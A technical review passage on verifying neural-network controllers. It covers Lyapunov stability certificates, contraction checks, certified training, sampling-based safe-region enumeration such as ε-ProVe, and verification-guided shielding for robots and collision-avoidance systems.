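Li and colleagues report the core's share as 0% for their six-variable systems because none of 50 million random samples landed in it. But for the planar quadrotor, a drone moving in a vertical plane, the average region fills very little of the box. Only about 80,000 of those samples would have landed in the region, so the core could still be a fifth as wide as the region. Whether this matters depends on how closely the drone has to hold its position.

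The iron-ball study uses a different method close to the target, where the system behaves almost like a linear one. The eigenvalues of that linear system show that it is stable, and the solver dReal then checks the remaining states.

The target also has to be a state where the system can rest. Li and colleagues found that two earlier continuous-time methods did not ensure this. One published controller for the double integrator applies a force of 0.37 at the target, where the force should be zero, so its stability guarantee does not hold. Their controller subtracts the network's output at the target from its output at every state, which guarantees the correct force at the target.

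### Region sizes and the cost of the proofs

Li and colleagues trained each system five times. The table gives average region volumes and, for each system with a formal proof, an example verification time. The volume units differ from row to row. The earlier methods all work in discrete time.

| System | State variables | Certified or estimated region | Largest earlier region | Strongest check passed | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
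|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 57.6 | 20.2 | Proof | 10.9 h | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 303 | 130 | Proof | 6 min | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, high torque | 2 | 2,947 | 488 | Proof | 25 min | 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, low torque | 2 | 1,169 | 306 | Proof | 28 min | 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, high limit | 2 | 122 | 24.1 | Proof | 1.9 min | 3.8 s |
| Path tracking, low limit | 2 | 73.8 | 14.9 | Proof | 2.4 min | 3.7 s |
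| Cartpole | 4 | 306 | 0.93 | Proof | No answer | 21 h |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 19,100 | 49.9 | Attack | – | – |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million | 44.5 | Attack | – | 58 h, for a smaller claim |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 43,100 | None | Attack | – | – |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | None | Sampled trajectories | – | – |

Li and colleagues summarise the gain in region size as 5 to 150,000 times, but their averages for three of the two-variable systems are only 2.3 to 3.8 times. The 150,000-fold gain is for the planar quadrotor, where they have no proof for the full region. The largest gain with a proof is about 330 times, for the cartpole.

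On the two-variable systems, α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas that does not use a graphics processor. But α,β-CROWN's proof time rose from four seconds with two variables to 21 hours for the cartpole, which has four. Training the cartpole controller took about two hours, about a tenth as long as the proof. For the double integrator, training took 22 minutes and the proof three seconds.

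### What attacks and sampled trajectories leave open

With six variables, Li and colleagues could not prove the decrease condition over the whole region. They relied instead on an attack, a gradient-based search for states that violate the condition, and found none. This does not prove that no such states exist, and it doesn't even support a statistical certificate, because the search does not draw states at random.

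The planar quadrotor has a weaker guarantee. With $c_1$ set to 0.2 and $c_2$ just 0.00001 higher, the verifier had to check only a thin shell. This proves that the drone never leaves the set where $V \le 0.2$, but the drone could still circle inside that set forever without approaching the target.

With twelve variables, longer attacks often found violations. Li and colleagues then simulated more than a million trajectories from the region, and all of them converged. If the starting states were drawn independently at random from the region, we can be 99.9% confident that at most about seven in a million fail to converge. This also assumes that the simulation is accurate and runs long enough to recognise convergence.

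A system can converge even if $V$ rises for a while, as it did from 0.7 in the one-dimensional example, so the successful simulations don't contradict the violations. The violations do mean that this $V$ is not a valid certificate. In a cartpole experiment, all the controllers passed the trajectory check after the first training stage alone, but none passed the attack or the formal proof.

### How α,β-CROWN settles a box

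α,β-CROWN works on boxes, but a level set can have almost any shape. An engineer could try to prove that $V$ falls throughout a box and then look for a level set inside it. The tutorial by Li and colleagues warns that this often fails even when a valid certificate exists. It would fail in the one-dimensional example, since $V$ rises in part of the range from −1 to 1. The tutorial therefore rewrites the condition so that every state in the box has to satisfy at least one of three inequalities:

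$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) \le -\kappa V(x), \qquad V(x) > c_2, \qquad V(x) < c_1,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the minimum rate of decrease.

The tool computes bounds on these quantities over the whole box. It discards the box if the bounds prove that $V$ falls fast enough everywhere in it, or that the box lies entirely outside the region or entirely inside the core. Otherwise it splits the box. A simple rule is to split the longest side, but it is often better to multiply each side's length by the slope of the linear bound along it and split the side with the largest product. For a box measuring 4 by 1 with slopes of 0.1 and 3, the products are 0.4 and 3, so this rule splits the shorter side.

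The tool can also choose the levels during the proof. If it finds a violating state while splitting boxes, it raises $c_1$ or lowers $c_2$ just enough to exclude that state. It doesn't need to recheck the boxes it has already discarded, because the new claim covers fewer states. If the two levels meet, there are no states left to certify. Earlier methods reran the whole verification for each candidate level.

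Continuous time makes the bounds harder to tighten, because $\nabla V\cdot f$ is a sum of products in which both factors vary. Suppose $p$ lies between $p_0$ and $p_1$, and $q$ is at least $q_0$. The tool can bound the product by

$$pq \le q_0\,p + p_1\,q - p_1 q_0,$$

which is too high by $(p_1 - p)(q - q_0)$. The error can be as large as the product of the two ranges. Halving both ranges reduces this maximum to a quarter, but every state variable adds another product and another direction to split.

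*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) avoids these products by using a ReLU network for $V$ and dividing the states along the boundaries where its ReLUs switch. Within each piece $V$ is linear, so its gradient is constant, and only the physics and the controller still vary. To check that $V$ is positive on a piece, the program only has to evaluate $V$ at the piece's corners. The authors report that their program lists the pieces over 150 times faster than competing tools. The number of pieces still grows with the size of the network, and they prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as the basic verification query. They also assume smooth dynamics, an assumption that a controller built from ReLUs would normally violate.

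The annual verification competition now also covers stability. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which tools check the decrease condition on random rings between two levels of $V$. The benchmark replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

Real systems also face disturbances, which the tutorial handles with a margin. In discrete time, suppose $V$ falls by a fraction $\kappa$ at each step without a disturbance, and a disturbance can raise it by at most $\nu$. If $V \le \rho$ now, the next value is at most $(1-\kappa)\rho + \nu$, which is no more than $\rho$ if $\nu \le \kappa\rho$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a disturbance can raise $V$ by as much as a tenth of $\rho$ at every step without pushing the system out of the region. The verifier has to treat the disturbance as extra inputs, which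 makes the search larger.

### Contraction, box by box

A Lyapunov function is defined relative to one target state, whereas contraction means that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially fast. Contraction is useful when the target moves, and it makes a system robust to disturbances and modelling errors.

Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, trains a controller together with a second network that defines the distance between states. The second network outputs a matrix $M(x)$, which can give more weight to some directions than others. If $Df$ is the matrix of derivatives of the dynamics and $\dot M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes along a trajectory, the system contracts at rate $c$ if

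$$A(x) = M\,Df + Df^{\top}M + \dot M + 2cM$$

has no positive eigenvalue at any state.

For each box, the program computes an interval for every entry of $A$ and builds a single worst-case matrix $G$. On the diagonal, $G$ has the upper ends of the intervals, and elsewhere it has the largest absolute values. If the largest eigenvalue of $G$ is zero or less, the box passes. Suppose both diagonal entries are at most −2 and the off-diagonal entry lies between −1 and 0.5. Then

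$$G = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues −1 and −3, and the box passes. If the off-diagonal entry could be as low as −2.5, the largest eigenvalue of $G$ would be 0.5 and the box would fail.

Davydov proposes splitting a failed box in half along every axis, which produces $2^n$ smaller boxes for a system with $n$ variables. That means four boxes for a pendulum, which has two variables, 64 for a system with six, and 4,096 for one with twelve. Halving a single axis would produce only two boxes at a time, but it might take more rounds.

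Some failures persist no matter how small the boxes are, because $G$ discards the signs of the off-diagonal entries. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with −1.5 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere has only negative eigenvalues. Its worst-case version has +1 in place of −1, which gives an eigenvalue of 0.5, so the test rejects the matrix even if the bounds are exact.

Davydov tested the method on an inverted pendulum, with 256 boxes at the start of training. The training penalises positive eigenvalues of $G$ in every box, so a penalty of zero is a proof. Whenever the penalty reached zero, the program enlarged the domain slightly. After 20,000 passes, the certified domain covered angles up to 160 degrees either side of upright and speeds up to 5.33 radians per second.

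This result guarantees less about where the pendulum ends up than a Lyapunov certificate would. A pendulum at the edge of the domain, at 160 degrees and still swinging outwards, leaves the box immediately whatever the controller does, and the certificate then no longer covers it. The tutorial's discrete-time method therefore first proves that the system cannot leave a level set, then checks contraction inside it. Davydov also sets $c$ to zero for simplicity. With that choice, an eigenvalue of exactly zero shows only that distances do not grow, and exponential convergence requires a strictly negative eigenvalue.

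### Training networks that are easy to verify

Two networks can behave identically and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The one-input controller from the first section had loose interval bounds because $x$ entered through two separate ReLU terms. A network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.3$ gives the same outputs for $x$ between 0 and 1, but its interval bounds are exact. Ordinary training does not select for the network that is easier to verify.

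Earlier methods trained on individual states that violated the decrease condition. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) instead train on boxes of states and penalise the verifier's upper bound on the violation in each box. The bound is a differentiable function of the weights, so training can lower it by removing real violations or by tightening the bound.

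Their training starts from a coarse grid. After each pass, it splits every box that still lacks a proof, choosing the axis that reduces the penalty most. The final verification starts from these boxes. An extra term in the training objective rewards a large region, because otherwise the network could satisfy the condition by making $V$ so high that the level set contains almost no states.

For a planar quadrotor in discrete time, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the certified region became 16 times larger. In a harder version, where the controller has to estimate the state from sensor readings, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours, and the region became 164 times larger. The tutorial reports a smaller speed-up for the planar quadrotor, a factor of five.

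*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose structure guarantees that $V$ is positive away from the target, so the verifier doesn't have to check that condition. The method can also extend the certified region beyond the training domain without retraining.

The effect of verifiability on control performance is less clear. Shi and colleagues report gains in verification time and region size, which don't measure how smoothly the drone flies or how much energy it uses. Some loss of performance is plausible, because tight bounds favour networks whose outputs change gradually, and such a controller may react less sharply. The required rate of decrease, $\kappa$, does at least set a minimum for how fast $V$ falls.

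Training can also fail more often. When Li and colleagues ran Shi and colleagues' method, it succeeded in one of five attempts on the cartpole and two of five on the low-torque pendulum, while their own two-stage method succeeded every time. On the planar quadrotor, though, the two-stage method produced a much larger region without a full proof, while a verifier could certify the regions from Shi and colleagues' method in under a minute. Those regions were easier to verify partly because the method works in discrete time, which avoids the products in $\nabla V\cdot f$.

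In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) restrict the network's weights during training and accept the controller only if it then passes a separate stability check. For one simple unstable system with a hard limit on the control force, they prove that such a neural controller achieves a lower long-run cost than any linear controller that respects the limit. Their stability theory covers only systems with linear physics. Because they compare only with linear controllers, their result does not show how much performance an unrestricted neural controller would have added.

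## Finding safe regions by sampling

Proof time grows quickly with the number of inputs. α,β-CROWN certified systems with two state variables in about four seconds but took 21 hours to certify one with four. A faster way to map the safe inputs is to run the network on a few thousand random inputs from each box and accept the box if all of them are safe. This produces a statistical certificate instead of a proof.

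### Listing every safe input

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, call the underlying problem AllDNN-Verification. The task is to find the set of all inputs that satisfy the property, rather than to determine whether any input violates it. For the one-input controller that is safe when $x > 0.3$, that set is the interval from 0.3 to 1.

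The difficulty comes from counting. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), by much the same group, shows that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions there are, and most researchers believe the hardest of these are much harder than finding a single solution. In the network that encodes a 3-SAT puzzle, each yes/no assignment that solves the puzzle is an input for which the clause outputs add up to the number of clauses, so counting those inputs counts the solutions. Listing all the safe inputs is at least as hard, because a complete list also gives the count.

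Even approximating the count is hard, because an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the true count would distinguish puzzles with no solution from those with at least one, which is enough to solve 3-SAT. Marzari and colleagues therefore restrict the answer to separate boxes, each at least $\varepsilon$ wide in every input, with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1. Safe regions too thin to hold such a box don't count.

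### How ε-ProVe sorts the boxes

Their program, ε-ProVe, first adds an output to the network that is negative exactly when the property fails. It starts with the whole domain as one box and repeats these steps:

1. Draw $n$ inputs uniformly at random from the box and run the network on them.
2. If no output is negative, list the box as safe.
3. If every output is negative, list the box as unsafe.
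4. Otherwise, split the box in two and test each part with new samples.

Splitting stops at a size limit, and boxes that are still mixed at that point do not count as safe.

Sampled outputs all lie within the network's true output range, while interval bounds enclose that range and can be loose. Sampling therefore avoids the extra splitting that loose bounds cause. In the one-input example, interval bounds could not certify $[0.375, 0.5]$ without splitting it, but every random sample from it passes. At width 1/16, sampling leaves one interval undecided and interval bounds leave three.

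However, the sampled interval can be too narrow. If the controller were safe only above 0.2501, the unsafe part of $[0.25, 0.5]$ would be 0.04% of the interval. About 25% of the time, 3,500 random samples would all miss it, and ε-ProVe would list the whole interval as safe.

### What a "safe" box guarantees

Each accepted box has a statistical certificate of the kind described in the first section. If all $n$ samples pass, at most a fraction $1 - R$ of the box is unsafe, with confidence $1 - R^n$, because a box with a larger unsafe fraction would pass with probability below $R^n$. This is a special case of a result on tolerance limits that Samuel Wilks published in 1942.

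The program draws separate samples for each box, so the guarantee holds for $m$ boxes at once with confidence

$$(1 - R^n)^m.$$

For $R = 0.995$ and $n = 3{,}250$, $R^n$ is about $8.4 \times 10^{-8}$, so the total confidence across 10,000 boxes is 99.9%. Keeping that confidence with ten times as many boxes would take only about 460 more samples per box. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 samples in their experiments.

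In the theorem, $m$ is the number of boxes the program returns. It should be the number tested, because every box with too many violations has its own small chance of passing. The experiments allowed up to 18 successive splits, which could mean about 524,000 tests. In that worst case, 3,500 samples per box give a confidence of 98.7%, still high but short of 99.9%.

A box that ε-ProVe labels safe can contain violations even when the guarantee holds. Marzari and colleagues showed this by running an exact counter on all 252 "safe" boxes for a small two-input network. Two of the boxes contained violations, on 0.03% and 0.05% of their area, so a sound verifier would not have certified them. Both fractions are well within the permitted 0.5% (which the paper misstates as 0.05%), and the two boxes together cover less than 0.002% of the domain.

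### How much of the safe set it is sure to find

The theorem has a second part, which guarantees that the listed boxes cover a certain share of the safe inputs. The program can lose a safe region if the region lies in a larger box whose samples all happen to be unsafe, because it then discards the whole box. By the same argument as before, at most a fraction $1 - R$ of a discarded box is safe. A cell that is $\varepsilon$ wide in each of $d$ inputs has volume $\varepsilon^d$, so a safe cell cannot be lost in this way if

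$$\varepsilon^d > 1 - R.$$

The cells form a grid, and a safe box usually does not line up with it, so only the cells completely inside the box count. A box $k$ cells wide can lose up to one cell's width at each end, which leaves at least $(k-2)/k$ of its width in each of the $d$ inputs. The program is sure to find at least $((k-2)/k)^d$ of the safe volume. This fraction is zero for $k = 2$, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee only when safe boxes are at least three cells ($3\varepsilon$) wide.

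No box can be wider than the domain, so $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/3 and $\varepsilon^d$ is at most $3^{-d}$. With four inputs, $3^{-4}$ is 0.0123, which is above the 0.005 that $R = 0.995$ requires. With five inputs, $3^{-5}$ is 0.0041, which is too small. The coverage guarantee is therefore empty from five inputs upwards. With fewer inputs it weakens quickly:

| Inputs | Smallest allowed $\varepsilon$ | Narrowest usable safe box ($3\varepsilon$) | Largest share the theorem can guarantee |
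|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.21 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.51 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.266 | 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.347 | 1.04 (impossible) | None |

The last column assumes the best case, in which the whole domain is safe. Raising $R$ restores the guarantee but requires many more samples. To guarantee half the safe volume with the five inputs of ACAS Xu, $1 - R$ would have to be about one in a million, which takes about 17 million samples per box.

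Even with two inputs, the coverage theorem does not apply to the experiments as Marzari and colleagues ran them. The theorem requires that cells not become too small, which limits it to seven halvings at $R = 0.995$, but the experiments allowed 18 splits. Marzari's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (2026), repeats the theorem with the same condition. The safety guarantee does not need this condition and holds for any number of inputs.

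### Results on small networks, aircraft and a robot

Coverage in practice was much better than the theorem can guarantee. The table compares ε-ProVe with an exact count for the two-input networks and with a million random samples for the others:

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share listed as safe | Time | Reference share | Reference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network A | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% | 234 min |
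| Small network B | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% | 196 min |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% | 0.6 s |
| Robot navigation A | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% | 0.6 s |
| Robot navigation B | 22 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation C | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 75.5 s | 55.93% | 0.4 s |

Drawing the million samples is faster than running ε-ProVe, but it estimates only how much of the domain is safe. Using a fallback also requires knowing where the safe inputs are.

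The ACAS Xu property is the "clear of conflict" rule that most of the networks broke in Katz and colleagues' tests. In Marzari and colleagues' experiments, 32 networks broke the rule, and for each of them between 0.15% and 2.8% of the property's domain was unsafe.

The robot networks take 22 inputs and choose among five actions. The property forbids one action in a potentially unsafe situation, such as when an obstacle is in front of the robot. With 22 inputs, 18 splits cannot divide every input even once, so ε-ProVe has to choose its splits well. It places each one where it best separates the safe samples from the unsafe ones. On the ACAS Xu network, splitting along a randomly chosen input instead produced 22,853 boxes and took over four minutes.

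The number of boxes affects how long the membership test takes at run time. Checking an ACAS Xu state against 2,462 boxes one by one could take nearly 25,000 comparisons. But the splits that produced the boxes form a tree, so a system that stores the tree needs at most 18 comparisons.

### Violations that random samples miss

A limit on unsafe volume gives weak protection when there are many inputs. Suppose a 22-input robot controller fails whenever every input is in the upper half of its range. The failing region is wide in every direction, but it fills only $2^{-22}$ of the domain, or about one part in four million. A batch of 3,500 samples misses it 99.9% of the time, and the program then accepts the whole domain as one box without splitting it. The program also accepted the whole domain for Robot navigation B in the table without splitting it. Marzari and colleagues confirmed that result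 with VeriNet, a formal verifier, and only that proof rules out such a failing region.

An attacker can use a gradient search to change the input step by step, pushing the output towards a violation. This search can find a region that random samples would almost never hit. That matters because researchers have used ε-ProVe to decide where a shield has to run and to check a robot's safety module.

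Gradient search has a different weakness, which Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. It explores only the neighbourhood of its current point and may miss failures elsewhere. An engineer could therefore run both searches on every box.

### Safe sets with a proof inside

Linear bounds can often certify part of a box even when they can't certify all of it. Suppose an input $x$ is safe when the output $y$ is at least 0, and a verifier proves that $y \ge 2x - 1$ for every $x$ in $[0, 1]$. The bound is negative for $x$ below 0.5, so it doesn't certify the whole box, but it does prove that every $x$ from 0.5 upwards is safe. A tool can keep that part and split the box to find more. The result is a sound inner approximation, which leaves out some safe inputs but contains no unsafe ones.

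*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a tool that can split a box by whether a chosen ReLU is on or off. This removes the error in that ReLU's bounds and works better than cutting the inputs when there are many of them. PREMAP2 also draws random samples, but it uses them to choose splits, adjust the bounds and estimate how much of the safe set it has covered. A sampling error can therefore make the coverage estimate wrong but cannot put an unsafe input in the certified region. With 2,000 samples, the 90% confidence interval for the covered share was less than one percentage point wide in most tasks.

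The tool can also weight the samples by how often inputs occur, to estimate the share of actual operation that the region covers instead of the region's volume. This works poorly if a few samples carry nearly all the weight. Björklund and colleagues therefore calculate how many equally weighted samples the set is equivalent to, and warn against relying on the estimate if that number is below about 1% of the actual number of samples.

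Two other methods from 2026 also produce sound inner approximations. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) compute an inner and an outer approximation together, for networks whose activations are Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLUs. If the target is a set of unsafe outputs, every input outside the outer approximation is provably safe. They applied the method to a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, and to a small language model, but only after replacing each with a simpler network. The proofs cover the replacements, which only experiments link to the originals.

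*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) addresses the closed-loop version, where the goal is to find states from which the system is certain to reach a target set. One of its methods starts with a box that contains all such states and shrinks it until a forward calculation proves that every remaining state leads to the target.

### Giving up completeness or giving up proof

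*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) compared the original PREMAP with ε-ProVe and a new sampling method, RF-ProVe. The task was to find the inputs for which a network chooses a particular output, such as "clear of conflict" in VerticalCAS. Each method could stop once it had covered 90% of those inputs for VerticalCAS and DubinsRejoin (an aerospace control task), or 75% for the lunar lander.

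| Task | Method | Regions | Share covered | Wrong inputs included | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VerticalCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VerticalCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VerticalCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
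| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| DubinsRejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| DubinsRejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| DubinsRejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VerticalCAS, most of the speedup came from accepting incomplete coverage. PREMAP was about 500 times faster than the exact method, and everything in its regions is still proved. Replacing the proofs with samples was another 20 to 40 times faster, but PREMAP took only 12.8 seconds, so the proof is worth the extra time for a controller of this size.

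The case for sampling is stronger on DubinsRejoin, where only RF-ProVe reached 90%. However, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues did not include PREMAP2 in their comparison, and Björklund and colleagues report that it is at least ten times faster than the original PREMAP on control tasks of this kind. PREMAP2 still hit its ten-minute limit on DubinsRejoin when computing an inner approximation.

RF-ProVe needs fewer regions because it draws them from many decision trees instead of a single sequence of splits. It labels 20,000 random inputs and uses them to train the trees, which have at most five levels of splits. Each tree divides the domain differently, and the program collects the boxes in which every labelled input has the desired output. It then tests most of these boxes with new samples and discards any that fail. For the lunar lander, this test reduced the incorrect share of the returned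 volume from 3.5% to 0.3%.

The stated confidence of 99.9% is too high for the whole collection of boxes. RF-ProVe's formula gives about 1,380 samples per box, which is enough for 99.9% confidence in one box but only about 87% in all 136 boxes on DubinsRejoin together. About 2,360 samples per box would raise the total to 99.9% with little extra computation. The program also skips the second test for boxes that already contain enough of the original samples. Those samples helped to select the box, so they are not an independent check. The measured errors were still below the permitted 0.5%.

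### Sampling to guide a proof

Sampling can also help choose which regions to verify. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and train a decision tree on them to choose where to cut the input space into boxes. The verifier CROWN then tries to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. A badly placed cut wastes time but cannot produce a false certificate. The method was up to ten times faster than basic splitting.

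Li, Chen and colleagues assume the inputs are normally distributed, and they always split the undecided box with the highest probability. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on how often the controller is safe, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. In the one-input example, interval bounds at width 1/16 certified everything from 0.375 to 1, or 62.5% of the domain. If the input has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that region contains 98.8% of the inputs. If the mean is 0.35 with the same standard deviation, it contains 40%.

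Combining sampling with computed bounds can produce a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the range of each unit inside the network by sampling, then computes linear bounds from those ranges. The bounds are tighter than usual, but they hold only with a stated confidence and for a stated fraction of the inputs.

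Clement and colleagues use sampling during training and a formal verifier for certification. They train a function $V$ to satisfy the condition that the system never leaves the region where $V \le 0$. A set of decision trees, similar to RF-ProVe's, searches for regions where the current $V$ violates this condition. The program checks each sampled state exactly before training on it, so a poorly drawn region only wastes samples. When the search stops finding violations, the verifier checks the whole domain. Compared with training on violations from gradient search, this method shortened certification on all the benchmarks and generally produced larger certified regions. The proof covers a ReLU network that approximates the system's physics, so it applies to the real system only where that approximation is exact.

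## Running a shield only where the proof fails

Tools such as ε-ProVe produce two lists of boxes, one where the network appears to be safe and one where it does not. For boxes on the second list, a collision-avoidance system can fall back on its lookup tables. A robot crossing an unfamiliar room has no such tables, so its fallback is a shield that computes a safe action on the spot. Because checking every action takes time, Davide Corsi, Guy Amir and four co-authors, including Sánchez (2024), proposed verification-guided shielding, which runs the shield only in regions where they could not certify the network.

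### Clean tests and a slow shield

Corsi, Amir and colleagues studied policies, which are controllers trained by trial and error to maximize reward. Five of their policies each completed 100 trials without a collision, but for each one a verifier found inputs at which it chooses an unsafe action. Both results can be true because after 100 clean trials we can be 95% confident only that a policy collides in fewer than about 3% of trials, and the robot may rarely meet some of the unsafe inputs.

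A permanent shield would catch all of these actions, but it would slow the controller down. In Particle World, a simulated task in which an agent must find its way across a two-dimensional grid, the permanent shield made runs 31 to 40 times slower. It changed only about 5% to 11% of the actions, and the rest were already acceptable. If engineers could prove in advance where the network always acts safely, they could skip the checks there.

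### How a specification becomes a shield

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the method behind the shields in this work. LTL is linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. A specification in LTL might require that a robot never turn left twice in a row. Standard LTL has only yes/no variables, so it cannot refer directly to a distance or a speed. The "modulo theories" version also allows comparisons between numbers.

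Their running example has an integer sensor reading $x$ and an integer output $y$. Two rules apply at every step:

1. If $x$ is below 10, the next output must be above 9.
2. If $x$ is 10 or more, the current output must be at most $x$.

The program first replaces each comparison ($x < 10$, $y > 9$ and $y \le x$) with a yes/no variable. These variables depend on each other. For example, if the reading $x$ is below 10, no output $y$ can be both above 9 and at most $x$. The program therefore works out which combinations of answers are possible for each reading, and finds three cases: readings up to 8, a reading of exactly 9, and readings of 10 or more. The first two cases differ because an output can be larger than $x$ without being above 9 when the reading is at most 8, but not when it is 9.

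This turns an infinite range of integers into a finite game. In each turn, the environment picks one of the three cases and the system answers with one of the possible combinations. A solver then finds the winning region, which contains every move that lets the system go on obeying the rules forever, whatever the environment does. For this example, the winning region amounts to a short table:

| Previous reading | Current reading | Permitted outputs |
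|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Below 10 | Any |
| 10 or more | 10 or more | At most $x$ |
| Below 10 | Below 10 | At least 10 |
| Below 10 | 10 or more | From 10 to $x$ |

Suppose the readings are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the network proposes 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four outputs are permitted. At the fifth step, the output must be at least 10 because the previous reading was 5, and at most 10 because the current reading is 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10. Every row of the table contains at least one permitted output for every possible reading, so the shield can always choose one.

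Shields can also be stricter than necessary. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues describe a simpler design that computes a single winning strategy and overrides any output that doesn't match the strategy's combination of answers. It is usually faster to build, but it rejects some outputs that break no rule. The program can also save time by treating readings up to 8 as 9. The shield might then reject an output of 2 for a reading of 0, although neither rule forbids it. Both shortcuts preserve safety but override the network more often. When several outputs are permitted, the shield can choose the one closest to the network's proposal.

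None of this requires access to the network's weights, so engineers can keep the same shield when they retrain the network, but they have to repeat any proof about the network.

### From sampled boxes to a switch

Verification-guided shielding first uses random samples to split the input domain into boxes listed as safe or unsafe, as ε-ProVe does, which takes minutes. Only the boxes listed as safe need further checking, because their guarantee is statistical, whereas a sampled violation is a real counterexample.

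Sampling removes most of the unsafe boxes before the slow verifier starts, which saves work. The verifier, Marabou, is the sound and complete successor to Reluplex. It rechecks each box that appears safe and moves the box to the unsafe list if it finds a counterexample. For the guarantee to hold, boxes that Marabou cannot settle in time must also move to that list.

Marabou has to prove the same rule that the shield enforces. Every action is then permitted, because either Marabou has proved the rule for that box or the shield has checked the action. A permitted action keeps the system in the winning region, where another permitted action always exists, so the system can switch the shield on and off without a gap in the safety guarantee. VerSAILLE's control envelopes extend a one-step check to a whole run by the same reasoning. If the rule depends on the past, as in the table above, the boxes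 have to include the previous reading as an input. For example, an output of 5 at a reading of 15 is permitted after another 15 but not after a 7.

At this point, about 60,000 unsafe boxes remained. Testing a state against them one by one takes up to 120,000 comparisons per input variable before the shield starts. The third step therefore groups nearby boxes into clusters and replaces each cluster with a larger region that contains all its boxes.

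Suppose a network with one input is unsafe somewhere in $[0, 0.1]$ and somewhere in $[0.2, 0.3]$. Clustering can replace these two intervals with $[0, 0.3]$. The shield then also runs at 0.15, where the network is certified, and checks an action that was already safe. This takes time, and a strict shield might replace the action with a different safe one. Clustering cannot cause the dangerous error of leaving the shield off in an unsafe box, because the larger region contains every box in the cluster.

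The extra volume can be large when the controller has many inputs. If two equal boxes touch only at a corner, the smallest box around them has twice their combined area with two inputs, and 512 times their combined volume with ten. A tree of the original splits, like the one for ACAS Xu, would avoid this extra volume.

The fourth step encodes the regions as a logical formula, which is meant to be more compact than the list of boxes. Each region becomes a condition such as "$x_1$ is between 0 and 0.3 and $x_2$ is between 0.5 and 0.6", and "or" joins the conditions. In the final step, the running system tests whether the current state lies in one of the regions. If it does, the shield checks the network's action. Otherwise, the system executes the action directly.

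### Results in two navigation tasks

Corsi, Amir and colleagues also tested the method on Mapless Navigation, in which a robot has to reach a target in an arena it has never seen.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with a permanent shield | 31 to 40 times | About 4.5 times |
| Slowdown with verification-guided shielding | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Proof of the apparently safe boxes | 1.44 to 2.26 hours per policy | Skipped |
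| Guarantee where the shield is off | Proof | Statistical certificate |

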